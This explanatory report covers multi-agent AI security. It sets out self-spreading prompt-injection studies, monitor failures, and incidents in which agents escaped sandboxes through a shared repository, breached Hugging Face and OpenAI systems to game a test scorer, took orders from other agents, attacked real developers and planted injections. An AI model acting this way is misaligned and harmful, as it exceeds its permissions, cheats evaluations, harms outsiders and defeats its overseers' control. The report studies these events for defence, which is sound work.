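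When a system contains different kinds of agents, an architect should calculate spread for the whole system rather than for each kind separately. Suppose each compromised email agent compromises 0.6 other email agents and 0.5 coding agents on average, and each coding agent compromises 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email agents. Within either group alone, the spread would die out, but each compromised agent produces 1.1 new ones in total. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a similar example, also with invented inputs, in which the combined figure is 1.092. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381.

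### AgentWorm and its predecessors

Researchers demonstrated self-copying attacks on agents in 2024. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari got the agents in a multi-agent system to pass a hostile instruction to one another. *Agent Smith* simulated up to a million agents that could read images and placed one manipulated image in a single agent's memory. Wang and Saxena recount that the image's effect then spread exponentially to almost all the agents through conversations between pairs.

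AgentWorm tested the idea on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active copies. Zhang and colleagues ran the program unmodified on a private network. They counted a trial as a success only if the target agent saved the hostile instruction in its configuration, carried it out after a restart, and passed it on during a routine conversation.

Of 2,250 trials, 450 on each of five models, 63% succeeded from end to end. The rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. The first attempt succeeded about 46% of the time on average, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have made the models look considerably safer.

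Attacks that arrived through a third-party add-on succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, attacks through add-ons succeeded 53% of the time.

To measure how far a compromise spreads, Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains and capped each at five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Direct messages spread less far because each agent rewrote the text, which weakened it, while the other two routes pointed to a file that stayed the same. Many of the add-on chains reached the five-hop cap, so they might have gone further without it.

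In a separate test, the instruction was still in the agent's configuration after five restarts in all 90 trials. The tests of distance and restarts used MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default and most compliant model, so other models would probably have produced shorter chains.

### Isolation and warnings

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on four of the models, where the attack succeeded 65% of the time without defences. They began with written warnings taken from the OpenClaw community. General advice to be careful reduced the rate to 55%, and telling agents to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. The most specific warning, which told agents never to change their own configuration on instructions from a message, web page or add-on, reduced it to 37%. When the attack still succeeded, it was usually because the agent found the warning and the hostile instruction in the same file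 and gave them equal authority.

OpenClaw's built-in controls work outside the model. One restricts the commands an agent can run. Another isolates the agent by running its tools in a temporary container, and discards any file changes when the session ends.

| Control | Saved in configuration | Carried out after restart | Passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
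| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Isolation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions and isolation have the same score in the last column, but only isolation stopped the spread. Agents with restricted commands couldn't carry out the harmful part of the instruction, but most still saved the instruction and passed it to other agents, one of which might have no restrictions. A company that checked only for harmful commands would wrongly conclude that it had contained the attack.

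The zero result for isolation is more dependable than most experimental results because the changes could not reach the agent's real files, whatever the model did. But it applies only to attacks that need those files. This kind of isolation would not necessarily stop a hostile message that does its damage within one session, and it would not stop the Payer from paying a false invoice.

Few people seem to use isolation. Zhang and colleagues searched OpenClaw configurations published on GitHub and found 14 from active deployments and 36 backups of configurations that people had used. None had isolation switched on. People who publish their configurations may be less careful than others, so the share of all users who switch it on could be higher.

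Warnings worked much better in another experiment. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and then spread to other agents. They put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one to promote a belief, such as the importance of whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans. Adding a brief warning to the other agents' main instructions made them almost immune.

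Harmful beliefs also spread less easily than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt a belief in AI supremacy, while DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model were susceptible. The team's layout also affected the spread. When the first agent could message only one teammate, the belief usually did not get past that teammate.

The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain the gap. AgentWorm's instruction ended up in the same file as the warning and was to make a technical change that could pass for routine maintenance, whereas the beliefs in *Mind Viruses* had little to do with the agents' work. The experiments also used mostly different models. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but its effect varies too much for an architect to base a cap on it.

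### Removing the first attacker is not enough

In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether defenders can stop an outbreak by finding and shutting down the agent that started it. They distinguish attack agents, which the attacker controls directly, from infected agents, which gave sound answers at first but changed after talking to other agents.

One study compared a defence that dealt only with the attack agents with one that also dealt with the agents they had infected. After three rounds of conversation, the share of agents behaving wrongly was higher when the infected agents remained, by 11% for attacks through memory and 30% for attacks through tools. The infected agents had become sources of infection themselves, so cutting off the original attackers did not stop the spread.

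INFA-Guard, the defence that Zhou and colleagues built from this finding, replaces the attack agents and corrects the infected agents' output. It looks for both kinds together, because an infected agent must have been infected by an agent it communicates with. On GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share of agents behaving wrongly from 67.5% to 2.1% for tool attacks and from 38.3% to 6.1% for memory attacks. It did less well against misleading text in a set of general-knowledge questions, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%.

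GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. INFA-Guard also has to observe at least one round of conversation before it can identify compromised agents, which is too late if the first round includes an irreversible payment. The finding about infected agents applies more broadly. After an incident, a company should check every agent that exchanged messages or shared memory with the first compromised agent, and then the agents that those agents reached.

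### Harm without a second compromise

A compromised agent can spread harm through other agents without compromising them, so checking those agents for infection won't help. Wang and Saxena call this "propagation without compromise" and give the example of share prices. A compromised trading agent sells heavily and the price falls. Other agents see the fall and sell too, which is a reasonable response to what they can observe, and their sales push the price down further. The same thing can happen when a lawyer cites an invented case in good faith, or when a doctor relies on a false entry in a patient's record.

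Wang and Saxena tested part of this argument in a simulated market. They recorded how three language models traded in different conditions, then filled the market with agents that made the same decisions. In one scenario, a large sale from outside the group lowered the price by 9.2%. The price fell by 17.3% when 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model were also trading, although nobody had attacked those agents. Agents based on an OpenAI model did not trade on price changes alone and had no effect.

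A false input can set off the same process. A fake headline about a company lowered the price by 0.1% when no agents were present. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% and the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. The agents' own orders caused the additional fall, so the attacker only had to publish the headline.

The controls that worked best acted on the market and the agents' accounts. Freezing new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall, without waiting for a model to respond, cut the drop after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1% and removed the agents' effect on the outside sale. Requiring a second source before acting on news stopped the headline crash but did not help with the outside sale, because the agents were responding to a real price.

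Stop-loss orders, a common safeguard, made matters far worse. These orders automatically sell an investor's shares once the shares have lost a set amount of value. With stop-losses at 3%, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half, because each round of forced sales triggered the next. A limit that only stopped the agent from trading didn't have this effect. Architects who set a cap for each agent should therefore also consider what happens when many agents reach their caps at once.

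The simulation used a thinly traded share and agents that all made decisions every four minutes. When the agents' intervals ranged from one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Wang and Saxena did not include a compromised agent that starts the selling, and they found no study that measures how far such an agent could move a market of other AI traders. Their results support the claim that uncompromised agents can amplify a disturbance, but they don't support any particular estimate of what one compromised agent could do.

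### Using one agent to check another

Many designs rely on a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give reasons in *Aligning AI Teams* to doubt that this works reliably, even when no agent is malicious. They gave the same software tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for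 Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it if they did. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for less of the gap on a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

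Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether each coder had a reviewer, the coders reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everyone, even when reviewers were told to concentrate on safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began.

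The study covers only Claude models, and none of its agents was compromised, so applying it to security requires an inference, though a fairly direct one. If uncompromised agents check less because others are involved, three reviewing agents may give much less than three times the protection of one. The safety lead poses a further problem because it is allowed to change any file, so anyone who compromised it could do the same.

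A reviewing agent can still help find mistakes, but it doesn't limit the blast radius without a check outside the models, like the authorisation check in the experiment by Safin and colleagues.

### From testbeds to deployed systems

None of these experiments measured spread among agents in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to move more slowly than theirs and succeed less often at each hop. Real channels are full of other messages, people may notice a strange request, and some operators change the default settings.

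They also projected how compromise might spread across 40,000 copies of OpenClaw if each compromised agent reached five others in every round. Even with Kimi-K2.5, *kq* would be 5 × 0.40 = 2. If operators cleaned up 5% of compromised agents per round, about 95% would end up compromised. If they cleaned up half, the share would still be between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. But the researchers assumed the five contacts, and they consider the testbed that produced the success rates too favourable to the attack. The projection is therefore useful for comparing controls, but not as a forecast.

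Newer models may also be much harder to compromise. If *q* were 0.21%, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's internal tests, a message would need about 476 readers before *kq* reached 1. A small team would have far fewer readers than this, but a public forum might not. The 0.21% rate is probably too low for messages between agents, because OpenAI tested content from third parties, and an agent may be more willing to trust a colleague that keeps asking. Matsuoka warns against applying success rates from one experiment to another for this sort of reason.

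The weaknesses seem to carry over between agent programs more consistently than the attack success rates do. When Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with extra security checks, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. The extra checks helped, but the attack didn't depend on a flaw in one product.

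There is little evidence from real incidents. As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had searched for but found no public case in which a hidden instruction spread widely among agents, lay dormant and then caused coordinated destruction, although several of these steps had occurred separately. Wu and colleagues say that their own results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak. They also say that reports of agents coordinating without permission, including in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, don't establish how the behaviour spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk from self-spreading ideas "real but currently limited".

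A company can estimate its own *k* by counting the agents that read each output, and its own *q* by testing how often those agents act on a planted, harmless instruction. It can do this only for agents it controls. Reid and colleagues note that when agents deal with those of other organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. A company may therefore know its own *k* and *q* without knowing how far a compromise would spread after leaving its network.

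## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion show about isolated agents?

The intrusion showed that agents in separate sandboxes aren't isolated from one another if they can all write to the same service. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate sandboxes used a shared software repository to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get passing scores on a test, and nobody had attacked them or planted text to mislead them. OpenAI missed several chances to stop them.

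Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the incident from the first signs in spring to the clean-up. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the history of its alerts and repairs comes from OpenAI alone.

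### A message board in a package repository

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents often need packages (ready-made pieces of software), so OpenAI let them fetch packages from its own copy of Artifactory, a repository made by JFrog. That copy could reach the internet to download whatever packages the agents asked for. Many sandboxes used the same credential to connect to it.

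On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't get. It left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The shared credential already gave them permission to write there, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information in the notes. An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. But the leaders who dealt with the repository in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report.

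### The missed chances

On 26 June, agents used another flaw in the service to become administrators of the repository. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the repository as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't have to stop. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the responders had already identified the channel that made it possible.

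On 4 July, the agents used the repository so heavily that it failed. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then brought a rebuilt copy online, which erased the messages as a side effect. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads (the jobs that run in the sandboxes) and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

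These repairs dealt with the credential and the known flaw, but the agents still shared a service that they could write to and that could reach the internet. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt repository came online, agents used it to reach an outside website. That afternoon they started a new message board, and in the evening another agent started the one that became the most popular. Agents could post on it with only the permissions needed to install packages, so revoking the old credentials did not stop them. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

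OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

### From a test to another company's servers

In ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its products so that it could measure its models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

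The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, although OpenAI's version didn't have one and they could have passed by submitting their flags. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

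On 10 July, an agent found credentials that 14 Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early the next day, it used a flaw in Hugging Face's service to read private files. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets for the live service.

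The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's unprotected application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models got into four accounts on four outside services, but that Modal's own platform was not breached.

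Activity dropped sharply early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

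By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Much of the damage to OpenAI's systems came in those five and a half hours, when agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July.

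### Who joined the attack, and why

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

During the attack, the board had 533 active agents that had been there for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Those that did were usually stuck on impossible tasks, so they had a reason to look for a way to cheat before they read any messages. We therefore can't infer that 90% of isolated agents would join an attack if they had the chance.

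The figure is also a poor estimate of *q*, the probability that one agent compromises another. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. These reasons overlap, but they suggest most agents joined because the attack served a goal they already had. They got the credentials and methods to pursue it from the board.

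Messages from other agents changed what some agents did. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

The rates would probably be much lower in OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An architect can learn more from how the agents communicated than from how many joined.

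The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so they did not examine the first message boards or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

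The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. About 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that the agents had falsified. The counts of agents and messages are more dependable than the findings about motives, because the investigators could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them.

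### What a list of single agents would have missed

An architect who considered only one agent's permissions, and assumed that the repository worked as intended, would have expected even the worst case to be far less harmful than what the group did.

| | One agent, judged by its permissions | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Packages from the repository | Outside websites, through the repository and the application on Modal |
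| Credentials | One shared credential for the repository | Administrator access to the repository, 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and many of Hugging Face's own |
| Contact with other agents | None | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| Working time | One agent's budget | Days of work that agents passed on to others |
| Reach into other companies | None | Code on 41 Hugging Face production workers |

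Some of these differences come from trusting the repository, and an architect could have found them by looking at one agent. A skilled adversary in that agent's place would search the repository for flaws because it was one of the few things the agent could reach. OpenAI's belief that the agents had no open internet access was true only if the repository worked correctly, which made the repository part of the trusted computing base. The repository was a poor thing to depend on, as the release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with finding eight separate security flaws (Willison, 2026).

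The direct controls worked at least once. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox from connecting to the internet. The agent then got out through the repository. A permission graph would have shown this path if it had included what the repository could reach as well as what the agents could. It would also have shown a path from each agent to every other, because each could read what the others wrote. An inventory of message channels should therefore include services that exist only to supply software, if several agents can write to them.

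The shared credential made the problem worse. It let agents write notes from May onwards without breaking any technical control, and in June it gave them the starting point for becoming administrators. Separate, read-only credentials would have made both harder, but they would not have been enough by themselves, because the July message boards didn't depend on the old credential.

Each agent had a limited budget of working time, but this did little to constrain the group. The agent that started the main board was running low when it met a newer agent with the same task and much more time left. It passed on its notes, and the newer agent went on to direct work by hundreds of others. Agents near the end of their budgets also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results could help the others. An agent working alone would have had no reason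 to do this.

A limit on each agent's outside requests would have had a similar weakness. Forlini reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. Divided equally among 700 agents, that is about 25 actions each. The agents certainly didn't share the work equally, but a large attack can still look small in each agent's records. As with the two Payers in the invoice example, the cap had to be shared, in this case by limiting the agents' combined traffic out of the repository.

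Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. They did not test this experimentally. The group also wasted much of its effort. Agents interfered with one another's work, and by 13 July they still had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI says its new research architecture assumes that any workload, service or node (a single machine in a cluster) may be compromised. The company has removed Artifactory from the environment where these sandboxes run. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which are better isolated from the underlying computer than ordinary containers are. The sandbox and the wider cluster each apply independent network controls to this code, so if one set fails, the other should still stop the code from getting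 out.

High-risk workloads are also barred from reaching the internet through another service, except for a controlled one that supplies cached pages for particular tasks. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from loosening its own network restrictions. These changes address the route the agents used in July. To counter unauthorised messages between agents, OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from unapproved sources and writing rules for when staff must escalate signs of coordination.

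Much of the redesign depends on monitoring. OpenAI uses AI systems to check its models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to the July tests. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

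This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and a monitor that would have caught a known attack may miss an unfamiliar one. The agents had reached the internet three days before the breach, so an alert a little more than a day before the breach could have come after they had left the sandbox.

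OpenAI received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue, so its new rule for the most severe alerts may matter more than the monitor. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders in June should have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

### Would better security have been enough?

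Some security experts think that ordinary precautions would have prevented the intrusion. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need access to this kind of repository and could have asked a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI probably should have disconnected the test environment from the outside world entirely.

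Saxe and Keirstead both commented before OpenAI published its technical report, and Saxe acknowledged not knowing the details of the set-up. The report strengthens Keirstead's argument, because a read-only store would have removed the message board as well as the route to the internet.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if their motives stay the same. Cotra wants common standards, enforced on every developer, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

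The events of July give this view some support, since agents got out again within two days of OpenAI's repairs. But OpenAI had kept the same kind of shared service, so the episode doesn't show that agents would have escaped from a properly disconnected environment. Keirstead's and Saxe's remedies are also easier to apply to a hacking test, which can run offline, than to agents such as the Payer and the Notifier, which need outside connections to do their work. A company using agents like these therefore has more reason to care what they would do with a route out.

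## What changes when the agent's own goals are the threat?

If an agent's own goals are the threat, an architect can't identify the dangerous agents by checking which ones read untrusted text. A misaligned model's tendencies come from training, persist after a restart and are present in every copy. Limits outside the model still work, but they have to hold even if all the copies misbehave at once. In 2026, several agents attacked real people and companies without any hostile text prompting them. As far as investigators can tell, the agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, so the incidents are weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own.

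### The untrusted-model assumption

AI control assumes that a model may deliberately act against its operators (the untrusted-model assumption), so safety must not depend on the model's good intentions. The field took shape in December 2023, when Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research published *AI Control*, which tested safety measures against a model that was trying to defeat them. Security engineers had long designed systems to handle untrusted programs, but those programs couldn't make plans or understand the security measures around them.

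AI companies now apply the assumption in reports on their own models. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) examined "sabotage risk", meaning harm caused largely by a model's own actions, excluding cases where people with harmful intentions play a central role. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic separates pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. It considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the context-dependent kind and "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the pervasive kind. Context-dependent misalignment is still a problem for a company that uses agents, because an agent could work well for months and then misbehave when a task goes badly.

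The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies a similar rule to its own tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### Injected and misaligned agents compared

| | Injected agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
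| When compromise begins | When the agent reads the hostile text | In training, though it may show only in some situations |
| Whether it ends with the session | Usually, unless the agent saved the text | No, because the next session uses the same model |
| Knowledge of the system | The attacker often has to guess | Whatever the agent can see, including its tools and instructions |
| Behaviour under test | Depends on whether testers try the right attacks | May change if the model recognises the test |
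| Correlation between copies | Copies fail together if they read the same text | Every copy has the same tendency |

Where a compromise starts affects which agents need the tightest limits. In the invoice system, filtering strangers' email helps protect the Reader from prompt injection. But misalignment could just as easily start with the Payer, and the filter would not prevent that.

After an injection, a company can clear the agent's memory and configuration and start again. If the agent is misaligned, the company has to replace the model, train it further or change whatever situation brings out the behaviour.

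An outside attacker may not know that the Payer has a $20,000 cap or that the accountant checks the bank statement once a day, but the Payer could learn both facts from its instructions or from refused payments. Architects should therefore choose limits that work even when the agent knows about them. A rolling cap still works in that case, whereas a surprise inspection loses much of its value once the agent can predict it.

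Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but much more often said they suspected a test.

### The AISI incident

Apart from the Hugging Face intrusion, the clearest case of agents acting against outsiders without an injection happened at AISI from 25 to 28 July 2026, during tests of how well models could hack. Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did too.

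AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. These conditions made an attack much easier than it would be in an ordinary product, but they don't explain why the agents chose targets unrelated to the test.

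In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It turned instead to a real open-source project, submitted a malicious change and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also left a prompt injection for other AI coding assistants. A misaligned agent can therefore be the source of an injection, and an architect who plans for misalignment and prompt injection separately could miss cases where the first leads to the second.

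The maintainer refused the malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI had set no limit that would have blocked the attack, so stopping it depended on a stranger's judgment. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and it tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October.

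### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated person. If it was simply mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by going back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 statements showing that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test, then let the model continue in a simulator with no internet access.

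With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Adding a section that prohibited the attack reduced this to three runs out of 25. The prohibition was far more effective than the factual statements, but three failures in 25 is still too many for a company to rely on it as a limit.

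Six of the seven models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models, all from Anthropic.

The researchers call Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning". The model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep one. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that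 let the model finish its task, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training.

To check whether the incident was a fluke, they also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges with clearly stated targets. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
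|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so an easier target or a more capable successor might produce a worse result. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, though it was still acting outside its instructions.

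### Real companies and ordinary websites

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own hacking tests, after a search that eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. In each, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

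Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. When it checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents, a new one that reviews a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic developed them after learning of the first incidents. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

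These were all hacking exercises, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the milder incidents it reported later give some reason for caution. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

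*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude's misbehaviour included an invented tip to the police, and that Anthropic responded by cutting web access in all its internal tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the police's complaint about a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the hacking incidents.

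### Weakened sandboxes

Anthropic also tests whether its models use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The difference between the two newer models is too small to matter.

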